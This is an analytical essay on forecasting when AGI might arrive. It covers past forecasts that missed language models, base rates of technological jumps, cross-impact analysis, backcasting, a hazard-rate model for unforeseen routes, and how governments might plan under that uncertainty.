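The study never mentions language models, although GPT-2 came out in 2019 and OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, within weeks of the study. The team wrote repeatedly about Nvidia, whose chips would be one of the most important parts of the coming combination, but they discussed the company as a supplier for traffic cameras, self-driving cars and training simulators.

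They did discuss general AI, and they expected it to come from brain science. In one chapter, Duncan argued that machines capable of human reasoning were likely by 2030. He expected a usable model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, by 2022. Researchers would then map the brain's four main lobes, taking two years for each, and build the results into neuromorphic chips. In another chapter, his colleague Vann judged a complete map of the human brain "highly unlikely" by 2035. Both forecasts could be right, since a working model of a region may need less detail than a complete map. But Duncan's timetable assumed that the regions responsible for reasoning would take no longer to map than those that control movement.

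If AGI arrives by 2030, Duncan will have predicted the date correctly but probably not how it would be achieved. This is a reason not to give forecasters much credit for a correct date alone.

An interview in an annex came closer to the real combination than anything in the team's six convergences. Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University told Duncan that people were starting to merge reinforcement learning with what he called a "no shot" model, which needs only general rules and then learns by itself. He thought this would produce machines that continually taught themselves new skills, perhaps within 10 to 15 years. His description is too loose to count as a prediction of reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI released four and a half years later.

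Three of the five members also added a dissenting note. They thought AI, quantum technology and information technology mattered more than the other five fields, and that software would change more than battlefield robots. They expected that when these three technologies matured together, abilities nobody had yet imagined would appear and spread quickly, though they admitted this was only intuition. They have been wrong about quantum technology so far, but they were right that software would move faster than robots. Their vague expectation of unimagined abilities has held up better than most of the team's specific forecasts.

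A single study by non-experts can't show that all such lists are poor, and a team of AI researchers would surely have included language models. But the specialists who contributed to the 2002 report also expected too much of brain–machine links. Both groups started from fields that were already attracting attention and asked what each might add to the others. This tends to produce a list of famous technologies and may miss the important part of a new combination, which can be as ordinary as a chip for video games.

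Lists of expected technology combinations are therefore a weak guide to the combinations they leave out, and failed predictions on those lists don't show that surprises are rare. Most of the Army team's forecasts for 2020 to 2025 failed, but GPT-3, reasoning models and AI with gold-medal performance in mathematics all arrived in those years.

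## How can a forecast allow for combinations nobody has named?

A forecaster can't list combinations she hasn't thought of, but she can estimate how often such surprises happen and allow for them. Insurers do this when they price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn. The methods available for AGI are much rougher, because insurers have records of millions of houses and nobody has records of many technologies on the verge of human-level ability.

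### How often technologies jump

A forecast could start with the history of discontinuities, which are sudden jumps in a measure of technology that equal many years of progress at its earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in substance in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new figure clearly broke with a well-established trend.

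Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year, or 0.5% in any five years.

Even this low rate is probably too high for technology in general. The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). Because they were looking for jumps, they found more than a random sample would contain, and they treat their figures as a loose upper bound.

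The rate also depends on whether it is measured per year or per data point. The researchers found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If an AI measure gained a new data point every quarter, this would imply a 25% chance of at least one jump in five years, 50 times the chance implied by the yearly rate. That is surely too high, because results that come every few months are usually small improvements, but the data don't show which unit is right.

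A jump of 100 years is also too large to look for when forecasting AGI. AI Impacts found that even AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a ten-year jump would equal about 33 doublings. A combination that brought AGI forward by only two years could determine whether it arrives by 2031, yet it wouldn't count as a discontinuity in the AI Impacts study.

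### Jumps that a forecaster could have seen coming

Some of the ten jumps came from steady trends that crossed a threshold. One example in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes gradually gained speed and range, and in 1919 one made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner.

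The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was even more predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling at thousands of miles an hour when its engines stop. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted a jump in the speed of intercontinental weapons.

Someone forecasting AI can look for the same pattern. AI already works much faster than people at many tasks, but this speed is of limited use in a job that the AI can't learn. If lasting memory became good enough for AI to learn such jobs, it might become useful in many of them at about the same time. The jump would look sudden in employment figures, even though speed and memory had both been improving for years.

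### A less selected sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid choosing them because they had jumped. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed large. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, 8% of the technologies would have had a large, robust jump, a quarter of the share AI Impacts found.

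Excluding printing, the technologies that had big jumps took an average of 88 years to have one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning. That is a chance of roughly 1% a year, but the individual times ranged from 13 to 163 years. For AI, Sempere guessed that there was a 30% chance of a large, robust jump ever happening and, if one was going to happen, a chance of about 2% a year. Together, these guesses imply a 2.9% chance over five years. Sempere admits that the adjustment for AI had no principled basis, and the judgements about the 50 technologies came mostly from reading Wikipedia.

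One commenter objected that almost anything looks continuous to someone who searches enough archives afterwards, and thought it more useful to ask whether a development surprised the people who had to make decisions. That test is better for forecasters, but such surprises are harder to count because few people in the past wrote down what they expected.

### Letting one event change another

In cross-impact analysis, forecasters start with particular events and estimate how each would change the chances of the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966 and first used it in a game called *Future*, a promotional gift from Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a possible event. A player rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely.

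Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes the full procedure:

1. List the events that matter, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the probability of each by a certain date.
3. For every pair, estimate how likely one event would be if the other happened.
4. Check that these numbers are consistent.
5. Have a computer run through the events many times in random order, adjusting the odds after each one, and count how often each event happens.

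Two events are enough to show why the fourth step is useful. Let C be the invention of a practical method of continual learning by the end of 2031, and let A be the arrival of AGI by then. A forecaster gives C a 30% chance and A a 15% chance, and thinks A would have a 40% chance if C happened. Her numbers have to satisfy

P(A) = P(C) × P(A if C) + P(not C) × P(A if not C).

The first product is 30% × 40%, or 12%, which leaves 3% for the second. She must therefore believe that AGI has only about a 4% chance without such a method, since 70% × 4.3% is 3%. If that seems too low to her, she has to change one of the other numbers. She couldn't have chosen 60% instead of 40%, because 30% × 60% is 18%, which is more than her overall forecast of 15%.

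The exercise also prepares her for news. If a company demonstrates the method in 2028, she will already have decided to raise her forecast to about 40%, so she will find it harder to dismiss the result as unimportant.

The procedure is laborious. Ten events need 90 judgements about pairs and 40 events need 1,560, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Looking only at pairs can also miss a combination with three essential parts, such as AlexNet. The worst problem is that an unlisted event has no effect on the results. A forecaster can add a card that reads "an unlisted combination removes a major obstacle", but she still has to guess its probability.

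*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers a simpler version of the same idea: a button, made by Daniel Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal, that generates random futures from the probabilities a user enters for a long list of developments. The button treats the developments as independent, so Kokotajlo suggests generating five years at a time and revising the probabilities before generating the next five. The futures were so wild that Kokotajlo once concluded that the probabilities behind them must be too high. The list had at least one notable success, since in June 2020 it included software that completes code as a programmer types, which Kokotajlo thought could multiply programmers' productivity.

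### Working backwards from a surprise

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advised American defence and intelligence agencies. Its committee valued technology forecasts much more for their potential to reduce surprise than for their accuracy.

The National Research Council distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. With risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. With uncertainty they know only the possible outcomes, and with ignorance they don't know even those. Combinations nobody has named fall under ignorance. The council's main remedy was to consult a much wider range of people, including young researchers and the general public. It points out that experts can miss a solution from a neighbouring field, which fits the evidence that outsiders produce many of the surprising successes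 in science.

The committee also recommended "backcasting", in which forecasters imagine a future and work backwards to what it would require. For AGI, they might imagine a company that hires an AI as a trainee accountant in 2030 and finds a year later that it has learned the job as well as a person would. The AI would need to retain what it learned, read messy documents reliably and know when to ask for help. The forecasters would list several ways to achieve each ability and choose early signs to watch for, such as a model that does a job measurably better in its sixth month than in its first.

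Working backwards from a finished technology can draw attention to an unglamorous part. The National Research Council describes the intercontinental missile as a combination of a rocket motor, a nuclear warhead and a guidance system, and says the guidance system made it effective. Someone who worked backwards from the missile would have known to follow progress in guidance.

The committee admitted that nobody can list every possible component or use of a technology. It thought that once people had imagined a particular result, they would more often be surprised by when it arrived than by its components. AI's record since 2012 mostly fits this view, because the components were usually public and the results came sooner than forecasters expected.

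There is little evidence that the committee's full system would work. The agencies had already paid for a trial platform, Signtific, which collected ideas about future technology. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) called Signtific's output "of no use" for producing a forecast, because the data contained too little detail and didn't record which regions the ideas came from. Backcasting is a sensible way to identify some combinations nobody has named, but it can't show how many remain.

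### Adding an unnamed route

The simplest way to allow for the rest is to treat them as an extra route to AGI with its own hazard rate. Let T be the chance of AGI from known trends, h the yearly hazard rate of the unnamed route, and n the number of years. If the two routes are independent, the chance of AGI is

1 − (1 − T)(1 − h)ⁿ.

Suppose known trends give a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, and the unnamed route has a hazard rate of 2% a year. The chance that the unnamed route fails five years in a row is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The chance that both routes fail is 0.9 × 0.904, or 81.4%, so the chance of AGI is about 18.6%.

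| Hazard rate of the unnamed route | Chance from that route over five years | Total chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| 1% a year | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| 2% a year | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| 5% a year | 22.6% | 30.4% |
| 10% a year | 41.0% | 46.9% |

A forecaster can easily make the total too high by counting the same progress twice. METR's time horizons already reflect the gains from combining language models with reinforcement learning, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements of some kind. The hazard rate should therefore cover only combinations that would bring AGI when the trend would not. The total will also be too high if the forecaster treats the two routes as independent when the same conditions favour both. In the extreme case, the unnamed route succeeds only when the trends would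 have succeeded anyway, and the total stays at 10%.

### How high should the hazard rate be?

AI Impacts' yearly rate would raise the total only to 10.4%, and Sempere's guess for AI would raise it to 12.6%. Both figures generously assume that any large jump in AI would produce AGI, but they leave out smaller jumps that might be enough.

AI's own history suggests a higher rate. There have been four major combinations since 2012, or about one every three and a half years. If one in 14 such combinations were enough to complete AGI, the hazard rate would be 2% a year.

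None of the four completed it, but this is weak evidence. If each had a one-in-14 chance, all four would fail 74% of the time. If each had a one-in-three chance, all four would still fail 20% of the time, and the hazard rate would be about 9.5% a year. The record therefore fits a hazard rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10% a year, and a total chance of AGI between 10% and about 45%. As with Davidson's rule, the result depends mostly on what the forecaster believed at the start.

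A rate of 2% is 20 times AI Impacts' base rate, so it is hard to justify from the general history of technology. It is easier to justify for AI, which is much closer to human ability than it was in 2012 and has far more people and computers searching for combinations. The rate is still a judgement, so anyone who uses it should also show the results for 0.5% and 5%.

### Surprises can also be obstacles

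So far the calculation has included only surprises that could speed up AGI. Kokotajlo's list also includes developments that could delay it, such as a stall in computer hardware, a global catastrophe, a general slowdown in science, or a public backlash that makes AGI research as unacceptable as human cloning.

Even after a successful jump, further progress may take a long time. Grace recounts that the first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and that a lasting replacement took another eight years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

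If unforeseen obstacles cut the chance from known trends from 10% to 8%, and the unnamed route still has a hazard rate of 2%, the total is

1 − 0.92 × 0.904 ≈ 16.8%.

This is only slightly below 18.6%, but it assumes that the obstacles don't affect the unnamed route. A war that destroyed chip factories would block both routes. Cutting the trend route's probability from 10% to 8% is equivalent to assuming a one-in-five chance that something blocks it completely. If the same obstacle also blocks the unnamed route, the total falls to 14.9%.

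The same allowances have the opposite effect on an optimistic forecast. Someone who thinks known trends give a 70% chance of AGI by 2031 would go up to 73% after adding the unnamed route, then down to 58% after allowing for a one-in-five chance of an obstacle that blocks every route. With these numbers, the two allowances together raise any forecast below about 28% and lower any forecast above it.

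### Do surprises favour early arrival or delay?

People who expect surprises to bring AGI early point out that only one route has to work, however many others fail. High-temperature superconductors are a good example. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists had taken a 1957 theory to rule them out at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

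People who expect delay can reply that large projects usually overrun, because every essential part has to be ready and any one of them can be late. Each ability that AGI still requires may have several possible solutions, but the system needs all the abilities.

A forecast might assume that AI lacks three abilities and that each has two known solutions, each with an independent 50% chance of working by 2031. The chance of achieving any one ability is then 75%, and the chance of achieving all three is 42%. Adding an unnamed third solution for each ability, with a 20% chance of working, raises those figures to 80% and 51%. But if each ability also has a 20% chance of meeting an unforeseen obstacle that blocks every solution, the chance of achieving all three falls to 26%. The obstacle has the larger effect because it matters whenever at least one solution would have worked, while the third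 solution matters only when both known ones fail.

When the known solutions are poor, the balance reverses. If each ability had only a 20% chance of being achieved with them, the combined chance would start at 0.8%, and the same two kinds of surprise would triple it to 2.4%. Unforeseen developments are therefore a better argument against very confident scepticism than for a confident prediction that AGI is near.

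### How could anyone test the claim?

The claim that something unforeseen may happen is compatible with every outcome, because a surprise could explain either an early or a late arrival of AGI. Critics are right that the claim alone supports no particular forecast. To be useful, it needs a probability, a deadline and an outcome that would count against it.

A hazard rate of 2% a year for AGI satisfies the first two requirements but is almost impossible to test. If the rate is correct, the unnamed route still has a 90% chance of producing nothing in five years, and observers would need about 148 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Past AGI forecasts don't help test the rate either because, as Sarma and colleagues note, none has yet resolved in a way that lets anyone check forecasters' accuracy.

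A practical test would use smaller, more frequent surprises. A forecaster could publish a list of every combination she considers promising, then predict a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 something absent from the list will push METR's time horizon to ten times its trend. A tenfold increase is about a year's growth at the current pace. She could make similar predictions for nine other measures, in AI and elsewhere. If her 30% is right and the measures are independent, she should see about three surprises, with less than a 3% chance of seeing none. Someone else would have to judge whether each method was missing from her list, because a vague entry such as "better memory" could cover almost anything.

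Researchers could also test the idea on old forecasts that people made from trends. They would add the same allowance for surprises to all of them and see whether the forecasts became more accurate overall. The allowance would have improved the forecasts for mathematics but made those for driverless cars worse. The test must include technologies that never arrived, or it would repeat AI Impacts' selection problem.

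### Planning when the date is unknown

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of trying to settle on a date, much as military planners prepare for attacks they think unlikely. They also recommend that governments state in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

The trigger would need a careful definition. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the code but people are still involved in most changes, so the trigger has been met if it means AI writing most of the code, but not if it means AI working alone. Sarma and colleagues also caution against responding automatically when AI crosses a threshold. AI has already passed professional exams and quickly reached a mass market without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that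 nobody can fully predict.

They suggest using different evidence for different decisions. Security agencies should respond when an AI first shows a dangerous ability, even if the AI is unreleased. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping workers, but they should build better unemployment insurance and retraining systems earlier, because these take years to set up.

How much the hazard rate matters to a decision depends on the cost of preparation and the losses it would prevent. If preparation costs C and would prevent losses of L should AGI arrive, it is worth paying for when the probability of AGI is greater than C/L. A $1 billion programme that would prevent $20 billion in losses is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, and the probability in every row of the table above is high enough. If the programme would prevent only $4 billion in losses, the probability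 has to exceed 25%, which requires a hazard rate of nearly 4%. Planners therefore need to argue about unnamed combinations only when the losses prevented are a few times the cost.

Preparing for an AGI that doesn't come can have large downsides. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation could favour big companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. Even if the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 18.6%, there is a more than 80% chance that it won't arrive by then.

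This favours preparations that are useful anyway, such as hiring public officials who can test AI systems, since today's models already need testing. It also favours caution about decisions that take years to reverse. A country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Geoffrey Hinton recommended, would now be short of them.
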